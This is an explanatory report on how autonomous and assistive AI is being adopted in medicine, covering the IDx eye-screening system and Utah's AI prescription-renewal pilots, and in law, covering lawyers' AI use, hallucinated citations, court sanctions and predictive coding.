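Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, but early treatment usually prevents it. Doctors therefore advise most people with diabetes to have their eyes checked every year or two, and many don't go. The ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff founded a company, IDx, to move the check into the ordinary doctor's office. Its product was first called IDx-DR and is now LumineticsCore, and the company is now Digital Diagnostics. An exam runs like this:

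1. An assistant with no background in eye care takes two photographs of each retina with a special camera.
2. The software checks whether the photographs are good enough. If they are not, the assistant takes them again, using drops to widen the pupils if necessary.
3. Within about a minute, the software reports either that it has detected more than mild retinopathy, in which case the patient should see an eye specialist, or that it has not, in which case the patient should return in 12 months.
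4. The clinic tells the patient and arranges any referral.

No eye doctor looks at the photographs before the patient gets the result.

The evidence for this system was unusually good for medical AI. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that recruited 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary care sites. The staff who ran the exams were new to the camera and had four hours of training. To establish who had the disease, professional photographers took more detailed images of the same eyes, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded them. The researchers set their targets in advance, at 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity.

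Of the 819 participants with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software flagged 173 of them (87.4%). It cleared 556 of the other 621 (89.5%). The researchers had recruited extra high-risk patients, and after they adjusted for this, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%. The trial measured accuracy, not whether fewer people lost their sight. But it tested the product on new patients in the setting where clinics would use it, which companies have rarely done for the radiology devices on the FDA's list.

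In April 2018 the FDA authorised the system through its De Novo route for new kinds of device. It was the first device the agency had allowed to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image.

### Liability and payment for the eye test

A family doctor usually can't tell from a photograph whether a retina is diseased, so their sign-off wouldn't mean much, and few doctors would want to be responsible for a result they couldn't judge. IDx dealt with this by accepting liability for its software's errors and carrying malpractice insurance. In 2019 the AMA adopted a similar position, that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for misdiagnoses their systems cause. IDx's promise applies only when a clinic uses the product as directed, and it would not protect a clinic that forgot to refer a patient with a positive result.

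A billing code for autonomous eye screening did not take effect until January 2021, and Medicare set a national price of roughly $45 per exam from 2022. By then the product had FDA authorisation, a good trial, a vendor that accepted liability and a way to bill.

### How little clinics used it

Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, counted claims for AI procedures in a very large US database from January 2018 to June 2023. Autonomous eye screening was the second most billed, with 15,097 claims, behind the heart software that Medicare also pays for, which had 67,306.

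About 30 million Americans have a diabetes diagnosis, so the count is roughly one exam for every 2,000 of them over the whole period. The true number is higher, because the database doesn't contain every claim and some clinics may not have billed. But even if the database missed nine exams out of ten, the exams would have reached only about 0.5% of diagnosed patients. The code also covers rival products, such as Eyenuk's EyeArt, which the FDA cleared in 2020.

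Low volume is probably a large part of the explanation. Suppose a family doctor has 2,000 patients, of whom 200 have diabetes, and half of those already see an eye specialist. That leaves 100 exams a year, or about two a week. At $45 each, they bring in $4,500, which has to cover the camera, the software and an assistant's time. An assistant who uses the camera only twice a week may also take more unusable pictures. A mammography centre, by contrast, could spread the cost of detection software over thousands of exams.

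Each positive result also creates work. If 10% of the patients screened have more than mild retinopathy, 1,000 exams at the trial's adjusted accuracy would produce about 87 correct referrals and 84 unnecessary ones. Clinic staff would have to find appointments for all 171 patients and check that they went.

Many patients referred to an eye specialist don't go. In a randomised trial by Wolf and colleagues (2024) of 164 young people with diabetes, everyone offered the AI exam at their diabetes clinic completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist had an exam within six months. But only 64% of the patients with an abnormal AI result went on to see a specialist.

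The eye exam mostly benefits the patient and the insurer, which avoids paying for advanced eye disease. It gives a primary care clinic work that someone else used to do, whereas an AI scribe takes over a chore the doctor already had. Authorisation, proof and vendor liability removed reasons to refuse the exam but didn't give the clinic a reason to adopt it. A much higher payment might have done so, as it seems to have for computer-aided mammography, so the eye exam is weak evidence against the importance of payment.

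### Utah's pilot programme

Prescription renewal requests also have to reach a doctor, but doctors would be glad to lose this task. In 2024, Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and gave it the power to relax state rules for companies that want to test AI. Each agreement covers one company, one product and a defined set of tasks for up to 12 months, with at most two extensions, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The agency that regulates the field also has to sign, and the office can end a pilot at any time.

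The first medical agreement went to Doctronic, which runs a free AI health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. The parties signed it in October 2025, and Utah announced the launch on 6 January 2026 (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*). Doctronic's AI can renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines for Utah residents, including antidepressants, contraceptives, blood thinners and drugs for high blood pressure. It can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

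The company's proposal, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published with its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, sets out the steps:

1. The patient opens an account, proves their identity and photographs the label of the medicine.
2. The software compares the label with a national prescription database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor.
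3. The chatbot asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent laboratory tests.
4. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the software prepares a 30-, 60- or 90-day prescription for the pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI. If the case is complicated, a doctor takes over.

Patients paid $4 per renewal at launch, according to Medical Economics (2026). The pharmacist can refer any AI renewal to a Doctronic doctor, and the patient can ask for one at any point.

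### Removing the doctor in stages

Under the Doctronic agreement, doctors give up control step by step. They first approve each prescription before it reaches the pharmacy, then review prescriptions the AI has already sent, and finally check a sample. Utah has used the same plan for two later pilots. Legion Health's AI, which the state approved in April 2026, renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants for stable patients. Nolla Health's AI, which launched on 5 October 2026, diagnoses acne and issues new prescriptions for it.

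| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew about 190 medicines | Renew psychiatric medicines | Diagnose and treat mild to moderate acne |
| Doctor approves first | 250 prescriptions in each drug group | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later checks | 5% to 10% each month | Random monthly sample | Weekly sample |
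| Agreement with doctors needed to advance | No figure in the original agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |

The figures for Legion come from a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, and Nolla's patient numbers come from Bruce (2026), *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Accounts of Nolla's stages differ in detail. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, says the second stage covers about 500 more patients. According to the state, two independent doctors approve every prescription in the first stage, and the last stage is a monthly check of at least 10% of cases.

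After the launch, Utah made it harder for Doctronic to move past the first step. The original agreement let the AI advance after 250 patients in total. Now each group of medicines has to reach 250 prescriptions separately, so prescriptions for blood pressure tablets don't count toward independence for antidepressants. The state also removed two medicines from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and a headache drug containing butalbital.

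### What the first months showed

In May 2026 Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals. In the remaining 9% they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor then reviewed the case. Out of every 1,000 requests, the published rates imply roughly the following:

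| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| First doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information | 65 |
| Neither doctor thought the renewal appropriate | 22 |
| AI passed the request to a doctor | 280 |
| Doctor thought that the AI had been too cautious | 87 |

On these numbers, the AI would have sent about 2% of all requests to the pharmacy against the judgement of both doctors. Doctronic itself rated the disagreements from early in the pilot as no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk, using a published scale of medical risk. According to the state's slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other.

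These results are encouraging for a first stage, but they can't show that the AI is safe without a doctor. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has since started an independent evaluation. They judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected, so they could easily miss a problem the chatbot never asked about. The 97% figure is also generous, because it counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two doctors accepted it. If Utah held Doctronic to the threshold it set for Legion, neither that figure nor the 91% from before the second doctor was added would be enough to advance.

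Doctronic claimed a 99.2% match with human clinicians at the launch, according to Fortune (2026). The figure comes from a study of 500 urgent-care video visits by the company's own scientists. The AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of cases, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. The study did not test prescription renewals.

*Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that, about three months in, the office had heard of no serious safety incidents. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. It had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because benefits will mostly be measured in later stages.

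The pilot is small, and after seven months Doctronic was still in the first stage, with a doctor approving every renewal. Matt Pavelle, its co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts", with many patients renewing one medicine and coming straight back to renew another. But the reported results are percentages from what Fierce Healthcare calls a small sample, so the number of patients is hard to estimate. The stricter rule for advancing also accounts for some of the delay, so the slow progress doesn't necessarily mean that patients lack interest.

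### Doctors' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on doctors' licences, learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because the doctor has to check for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Alan Smith, the board's chair, gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). Smith often finds that a patient's condition has changed after six months.

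State officials refused the board's demand for an immediate halt the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. This was a good answer to that demand, but it did not address the board's main worry about renewals that no doctor reviews. The two sides have since formed a joint working group, and board members took part in planning the Nolla pilot.

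National groups raised the same worry. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and medical students, urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence of safety. It warned that doctors who review an AI's recommendations may come to trust them too much, which would inflate the agreement rates that Utah uses to decide when to remove the doctors. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected to reducing human review over time. John Whyte, chief executive of the AMA, told Fortune that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk.

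Doctronic replies that the present system is worse than the company's critics assume. Clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, and people miss doses while they wait. Pavelle attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US to patients not taking their medicines, and about 30% of that problem to difficulty getting a prescription. The death figure is an old, often repeated estimate, and nobody has yet shown that faster renewals in Utah reduce these deaths. But Doctronic is right to compare its chatbot with current practice. A chatbot that asks eight kinds of question about each medicine may well be more thorough than a busy clinic that approves a refill with one click.

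Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes AI in medicine, attributes the resistance mainly to doctors' fears for their income and jobs. Some doctors may have that motive, but the request for evidence still needs an answer. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, isn't opposed to AI prescribing but thinks Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch.

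### Who answers for a bad prescription

Doctronic says its malpractice policy, which covers the AI, is the first of its kind. Utah now requires every company in the programme to carry insurance for AI errors or to insure itself. The state's agreement with Doctronic preserved patients' right to sue. Its later agreement with Nolla also explicitly forbids the company to limit its liability for medical harm in its user terms, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026).

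A licensed doctor's name still goes on every prescription, even if no doctor has seen it. In return, the licensing division agreed not to discipline Doctronic's doctors merely for being the named prescriber of an AI renewal. The agreement does not clearly protect them from lawsuits, and a source told Drug Topics (2026) that Doctronic has acknowledged that both the company and its doctors are liable.

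It is unclear how a court would divide the blame. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello said courts haven't settled whether the company has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs, mostly because the question hasn't come before them. IDx's arrangement was simpler, since the vendor accepted responsibility for the reading and no doctor had to sign it.

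Both cases suggest that someone has to explicitly accept liability before a doctor can stop signing. AI scribes didn't need this because the doctor still signs the note. An autonomous system removes the person who would normally be responsible, and the clinic, the patient and the regulator all want to know who is responsible instead. Insurance also gives the vendor a financial reason to keep errors down, though only if patients notice the errors and sue.

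### A quick start and a narrow scope

Utah opened the first pilot to patients less than three months after signing the agreement. By October 2026 it had approved pilots by at least five companies, including August AI, which renews prescriptions, and Expect Fitness, which offers physical therapy exercises. State officials had asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the experiment, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

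Regulators could move this fast because each pilot allows the AI to do very little. In Nolla's service, for example, patients pay $4.99 a month, upload photographs of their face and answer questions about their health. The AI may prescribe only topical treatments, such as creams, from a short list. It must turn away or hand over anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. The likely harm from a mistake is irritated skin or a few weeks of ineffective treatment.

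The same limits keep the market small. The first two stages of the Nolla pilot cover about 500 people in a state of roughly 3.5 million. Companies accept this because they expect to expand. Nolla is exploring birth control, and Fadul would like to treat patients from the age of 13. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs, including some for diabetes. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Mello calls the risk "scope creep", in which a vendor makes major changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny the tool got at the start. Mello also compares the pilot to the camel's nose in the tent in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

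The eye exam had a similarly narrow scope. The FDA authorised it to detect one disease, retinopathy, in adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with it. A patient with glaucoma could get a negative result and wrongly conclude that their eyes were healthy. The narrow scope made the exam easier to prove safe, but it also meant a clinic bought a camera to screen for only one disease.

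### Proposals to let AI prescribe elsewhere

Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for companies testing AI, and Arizona and Delaware run similar programmes (Hooper Lundy, a health law firm). Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona. Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services permanently, many based on a template from the Cicero Institute. Utah is considering several permanent models. In one, an AI would pass an FDA evaluation and complete a "digital residency" under state monitoring, after which the licensing division would oversee it as it does doctors.

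The Healthy Technology Act, a federal bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved or cleared it.

Doctronic treats its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and its executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. An FDA spokesperson said in July 2026 that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots, and the agency has indicated that it will take a hands-off approach. A future administration could decide that software that chooses a patient's treatment is a medical device. A company that had grown state by state might then need a trial like the one IDx ran before selling any exams.

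Federal health officials are promoting AI physicians, according to *Trump administration pushes for AI physicians* in Becker's Physician Leadership. Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, predicted in the same report that people will at some point trust an AI too much and that patients will probably die as a result. Pennsylvania has already sued an AI company for allegedly impersonating doctors. One serious injury in a pilot could stall bills in several states, because Utah's programme is the main example their sponsors can cite.

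## AI for legal research and drafting

Companies in the Utah pilots hope to remove the doctor's approval from routine prescriptions. AI has spread much faster among lawyers, who still read and sign what it drafts. In surveys from autumn 2025 and winter 2025–26, roughly three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, about 70% of respondents used AI at work every week. During those three years, courts were punishing lawyers for citing cases that AI had invented.

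### What lawyers use

The most common tools are general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In a survey by 8am, which sells billing and case management software to law firms, 69% of legal professionals used general AI tools for work, and 42% used tools made for lawyers (LawNext, 2026). Users of general tools mostly drafted letters and emails or did general research (58% each). Users of legal tools mostly did legal research (58%) and drafted documents (49%).

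Some legal AI tools extend Westlaw and Lexis, the two large databases of court decisions and statutes that US lawyers have paid for since the 1970s. Their owners, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, have added AI that answers questions in prose and links to the cases it relies on. Harvey, made by a start-up, and CoCounsel, from Thomson Reuters, cover more of a lawyer's work. A lawyer can upload a few hundred contracts and ask which of them let the other side cancel, or ask for the first draft of a memo. Anthropic, which supplies a model that Harvey runs on, says in *Legal AI platform* that Harvey drafts from the firm's own past documents, so the lawyer starts with a draft close to the house style.

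### What the surveys found

Four recent surveys put AI use among lawyers at about 70% or more. The figures come from LawNext, Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), the North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* and Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026). All four survey sponsors sell products to lawyers, and Law360 belongs to LexisNexis.

| Sponsor | Who answered | Result |
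|---|---|---|
| 8am, autumn 2025 | More than 1,300 legal professionals, 83% of them in firms of five lawyers or fewer | 69% use general AI tools for work, up from 31% a year earlier |
| Law360 Pulse, November 2025 to January 2026 | 395 law firm lawyers and 111 in-house lawyers | 70% of firm lawyers use AI at least weekly; 47% use it three or more times a week, up from 27% |
| Clio, 2026 | US legal professionals | 71% of solo lawyers and 75% of small firms use AI |
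| Bloomberg Law, published June 2026 | More than 700 lawyers | 83% use AI at work |

The 8am sample differs a good deal from Law360's because it includes many paralegals and office staff as well as lawyers. Yet the 8am respondents who used AI daily, several times a week or once a week add up to 71%, almost the same as Law360's 70%. The earlier 8am figure of 31% is also close to the American Bar Association's 30% for 2024. The rise is therefore probably real, although people with no interest in AI may have skipped all of these surveys.

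Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026) reports that all 40 firms with at least 500 lawyers that described their technology used legal AI tools in 2025. This figure measures adoption by firms rather than by individual lawyers, and firms that chose not to answer the question may have had less to report. Norton Rose Fulbright, one of the firms surveyed, said that 80% of its lawyers had adopted the tools.

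None of these surveys measured depth of use, which may well be low. Jen Leonard, a consultant to law firms, told Law360 that lawyers mostly use AI for "surface level" tasks such as summarising documents and polishing emails.

Lawyers have also become less enthusiastic as they use AI more. Among firm lawyers who used it at least three times a week, the share with a positive view fell from 73% to 51% in a year, with most of the shift going to neutral. Joe Green, chief innovation officer at the law firm Gunderson Dettmer, thinks people who try the tools on more complex work find that it takes more effort than they expected. The drop in enthusiasm hasn't reduced use so far.

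### Why individuals moved before firms

In the 8am survey, 46% of firms had adopted general AI tools, compared with 69% of individuals. 8am (2026) infers that many people use the tools without their firm's approval. The gap may be wider outside solo practice, because about 45% of respondents were solo practitioners, for whom personal use and firm use are the same. If they answered both questions consistently, the 23-point gap comes entirely from the other 55% of respondents, among whom it would be about 42 points.

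A lawyer can open a chatbot in a browser, try it on one letter and judge the result immediately, without anyone approving a budget. A firm takes longer because it has to vet the vendor, write a policy and train people. Dan Surowiec, chief information officer at Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, told Bloomberg Law that these tasks were holding up adoption at his firm even though its lawyers were keen, and that he had never seen this kind of "pull for new technology". Many small firms skip the preparation. In the 8am survey, 54% of respondents said that their firm offered no training in responsible AI use and had no plans to offer any.

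Firms worry most about confidentiality. Lawyers must keep their clients' information secret, and a public chatbot sends whatever a lawyer types to another company's servers. Some providers also use that text to train later models. When 8am asked what held firms back from using AI, 46% of respondents named data security as a significant barrier, 42% named ethical concerns, and 39% named attorney-client privilege, the rule that lets clients keep legal advice from the other side. Only 24% named cost.

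Clients also limit how law firms use AI. Jeff Cody, a managing partner at Norton Rose Fulbright, said that most clients expect lawyers to use AI, but that clients in highly regulated sectors with very sensitive data have different tolerances for it. A firm that acts for both kinds of client has to keep some clients' documents out of its AI tools or ask those clients first. Public defenders, who represent people who can't afford a lawyer, face similar obstacles with less money. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), Cheong, Liu and colleagues interviewed 17 people who work in public defence and found that costs, restrictive office norms, confidentiality risks and poor tools all constrained adoption.

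These obstacles favour software that a firm already has. Of the firms that had adopted legal AI tools, 52% said one reason was that the AI was built into software they already trusted and used. Hospitals chose AI from their record vendors for much the same reason.

### Who gains from faster work

AI drafting fits how law firms already divide their work. A junior lawyer writes a first draft, and a senior lawyer corrects it, signs it and takes responsibility for it, as a doctor does with a scribe's note. If AI writes the first draft, the senior lawyer's work changes little, and the firm saves expensive junior hours.

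Hourly billing weakens a law firm's incentive to save time with AI. Suppose a firm charges $400 an hour for a junior lawyer and a contract review takes ten hours. If AI cuts the review to six hours, the bill falls from $4,000 to $2,400, and the firm loses revenue unless the junior fills the other four hours with paid work. With a fixed fee of $4,000, the firm would keep the whole saving. However, the North Carolina Bar Association cites Clio's finding that 86% of solo lawyers and 78% of small firms had not adjusted their prices for AI. Only about a third of them said AI had increased their revenue.

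Clients could push firms to lower their bills, but the evidence that they do is mixed. Only 6% of 8am's respondents said clients were asking for AI-related price cuts. Large companies are more demanding. Legal IT Insider's *RSGI’s second Harvey report shows jump in adoption* (2026) covers a study that Harvey commissioned from the advisory firm RSGI, which looked at 60 law firms and 27 company legal departments that use Harvey. Almost half of the legal departments had required their outside law firms to use AI, but only one department reported lower costs as a result. While 61% of the law firms said they had raised Harvey's efficiencies with clients, only 4% of the legal departments said a firm had done so.

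Firms seem to be keeping the gains for now and using the time saved for more work. In the RSGI study, 89% of law firms said Harvey let them take on more. Among the firms that could track the change, 59% reported that lawyers who used Harvey billed more of their time, and 53% that those lawyers were more profitable. The figures are probably flattering, because they come from a vendor's customers describing a product they chose, but they suggest why hourly billing has not stopped adoption at firms with plenty of work. Bloomberg Law found that competition was the main reason firms adopted AI. In the 8am survey, only 17% of respondents at firms with more than 20 lawyers felt no pressure to keep up with rivals, compared with 39% overall.

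### What controlled trials found

The best evidence on speed and quality comes from randomised trials, mostly with law students. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, gave 59 students realistic legal tasks, with or without GPT-4, and graded the results without knowing who had used it. Students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but their work improved only slightly and inconsistently.

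A later trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested newer tools on upper-level law students. One group used Vincent AI, a legal tool tied to a database, and another used o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons in steps before answering. Both groups did better work than students without AI. Productivity rose in five of the six tasks, by roughly 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and 34% to 140% with o1-preview. Students with o1-preview handed in more invented material than students without AI, while those with Vincent AI handed in about the same amount.

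The design of a tool can matter as much as the model behind it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students read legal complaints. AI that highlighted the important passages cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone saved no time. The 2026 paper's own trial tested an AI assistant for reviewing debt collection cases in which the defendant never replied. The assistant marked and cited the passages behind its answers, and its users were faster and more accurate. Highlights are quicker to check than summaries because checking a summary requires reading the original.

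Students may gain more from AI than experienced lawyers, who need less help and know the law in their field. Bloomberg Law describes AI's effect in practice as less than an "efficiency bombshell". In the 8am survey, 38% of AI users thought they saved between one and five hours a week. Doctors overestimated how much time scribes saved them, so lawyers may be doing the same.

### Why retrieval reduces invented cases but does not end them

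A chatbot without a database writes a citation the way it writes any other text, by predicting what is likely to come next. Legal citations follow a strict format of party names, volume and page, so a model can produce a convincing one for a case that never existed. People call this kind of error a hallucination. Research tools reduce it with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which adds a search before the model writes:

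1. The provider splits its court decisions and statutes into passages and indexes them.
2. When a lawyer asks a question, the software searches the index for the closest passages, either by matching words or by comparing numerical representations of their meaning.
3. The software gives the best matches to the language model, along with the question and an instruction to answer from them.
4. The model writes an answer that links to the passages.
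5. The lawyer opens the links and reads the cases.

When a search gives the model real passages, the model can copy a citation instead of making one up. But the search can miss the most important case, or return one from the wrong state or one that a higher court has overturned. The model can also misread a passage or fill a gap with something from its training. Questions that contain a mistake are a particular problem. If a lawyer asks why a contract is void without a witness when the law doesn't require one, the model may invent a reason.

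In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) measured how much the search method affects the answers. They built eight systems from two search methods and four language models, and asked 317 questions about EU data protection law and a national civil code. With GPT-5 and a search that matched words, 20% of answers about data protection contained at least one claim that the evidence did not support. With GPT-5 and a search that matched meaning, the share was 36%. Across all the systems and both bodies of law, it ranged from 8% to 48%. Most of the faulty answers had only one unsupported claim.

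Tests of commercial tools have also found many errors. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a Stanford evaluation in which retrieval-based research tools, some of them marketed as free of hallucinations, hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested the AI features that Westlaw and LexisNexis sell for statutory surveys, in which a lawyer compares the law on one point across many states. On state unemployment insurance rules, Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis's 64%, both worse than a standard retrieval system. Error rates on ordinary questions are likely to be lower, because a statutory survey requires the tool to find the right provision in every state.

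These tests used models that are now a year or more old. Stronger models should make fewer mistakes, but improvement has not been steady. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gave 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. It counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or the name did not match the reference. The hallucination rate fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with the mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

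Even the lowest of those rates is too high for a lawyer to skip checking. If errors are independent, a brief with 30 citations has about a 31% chance of containing at least one invented case at a rate of 1.23% per citation, and about an 87% chance at 6.57%.

Some errors in AI legal work are much easier to find than others. The Free Law Project, a non-profit, has a free website that can show in moments whether a cited case exists. Someone has to read the case to find out whether it supports the point, and a lawyer has to know the client's case well to notice that a draft has given away an argument the client needed. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), written for the Free Law Project, cites research by Harvey in which the strongest models sometimes gave away such arguments or relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

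Liu and colleagues tested whether AI could check legal citations. Their best system, built on GPT-5, found 84.4% of the faulty citations they had planted in real briefs. Its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms was 55%, which implies that only about four in ten of its warnings were correct. A lawyer would still have to check each flagged citation, but that is less work than checking every citation.

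### Ethics rules and court sanctions

The American Bar Association set out how its model ethics rules apply to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. The opinion is advisory, but nearly all states base their own rules on the same model. Lawyers may use AI under it, with duties that mostly existed before:

- They must understand the tool's limits and check its output. How much checking they owe depends on the tool and the task.
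- They must get a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that learns from what users type. A standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough.
- They must check citations before they file anything in court, and correct any errors.
- Senior lawyers must set policies and see that staff get training.
- Lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they actually spent, so they cannot bill the hours that AI saved.

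Courts punish lawyers who fail to check AI output. In the first well-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, began a public database of court cases like this one in spring 2025. It held 116 cases that May (Willison, 2025), 712 by late December (Bloomberg Law, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 on 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

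The number of new cases has started to fall. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had 117 for the fourth quarter with more than five weeks left, a pace of about 200 for the whole quarter. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. Some recent cases may not have reached him yet, so the latest drop is less certain than the earlier ones.

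Most of the cases involve people who represent themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers. That is few for a profession with about 1.3 million members in the United States alone. Even if all 800 lawyers were American and courts noticed only one offender in ten, fewer than 1% of US lawyers would have filed invented material. Charlotin does not think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

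Penalties for AI citation errors vary widely. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware imposed $3,000 in sanctions on two lawyers and spared a third who had received the brief at the last minute. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ended a case over a lawyer's false citations and ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who found them. Large firms also make mistakes, and Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious in the country, apologised to a bankruptcy judge for filing documents full of errors.

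Sanctions have probably made lawyers check AI output more, but they give lawyers little reason to stop using AI. Judges punish the failure to check, which a lawyer can avoid by looking up each case. Much of what lawyers use AI for, such as emails and summaries, involves no citations. Liu and colleagues add that sanctions come after the damage and fall unevenly. Some lawyers who failed to check told judges they had lacked time, a problem that fines do not solve.

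Courts are now adding citation checks to their rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new state court rule that requires filings to include verification that the authorities exist and the citations are accurate. Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a filing should vouch for its citations and quotations. These rules clarify who is responsible while leaving lawyers free to use AI. Doctors using AI have little comparable guidance.

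### Predictive coding, the slow precedent

An older legal technology had court approval and good evidence and still spread slowly. In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over the relevant documents it holds, which can mean searching millions of emails. Teams of lawyers used to read them one by one, or read those that matched a list of keywords. Predictive coding, also called technology-assisted review, works differently:

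1. A lawyer who knows the case labels a sample of documents as relevant or not.
2. Software learns from the labels and scores all the other documents.
3. Lawyers read the documents with high scores.
4. They also check a random sample of the rest to estimate how many relevant documents they have missed.

In a 2011 study, Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack compared full human review with technology-assisted review, in which software helps lawyers find the relevant documents in a large collection. The software-assisted method found more of the relevant documents with fewer false alarms, and people had to read only about 2% of the collection on average. In February 2012, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, Judge Andrew Peck in New York became the first US judge to approve the method. By 2015 he regarded a party's right to use it as settled law. But in 2016, in *Hyles v. New York City*, he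 declined to force the city to use it, although he thought it better than keyword searches. He reasoned that it might one day be so common that refusing it would be unreasonable, but that it was not yet common enough.

Legal approval and proof of benefit were therefore not enough for the tool to spread fast. The most likely obstacles were in how lawyers had to use it. It was worth using only in cases with very many documents. A lawyer could not try it alone, because the opposing side could dispute how the software had learned and how many documents it had missed, and few lawyers knew enough statistics to defend the results. Checking its work was also harder than checking a letter, since the worst errors were relevant documents that nobody had read. Law firms also billed for the hours that the software saved, but hourly billing was probably not the main obstacle, since generative AI has spread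 despite also reducing billable hours.

### What legal agents do without review

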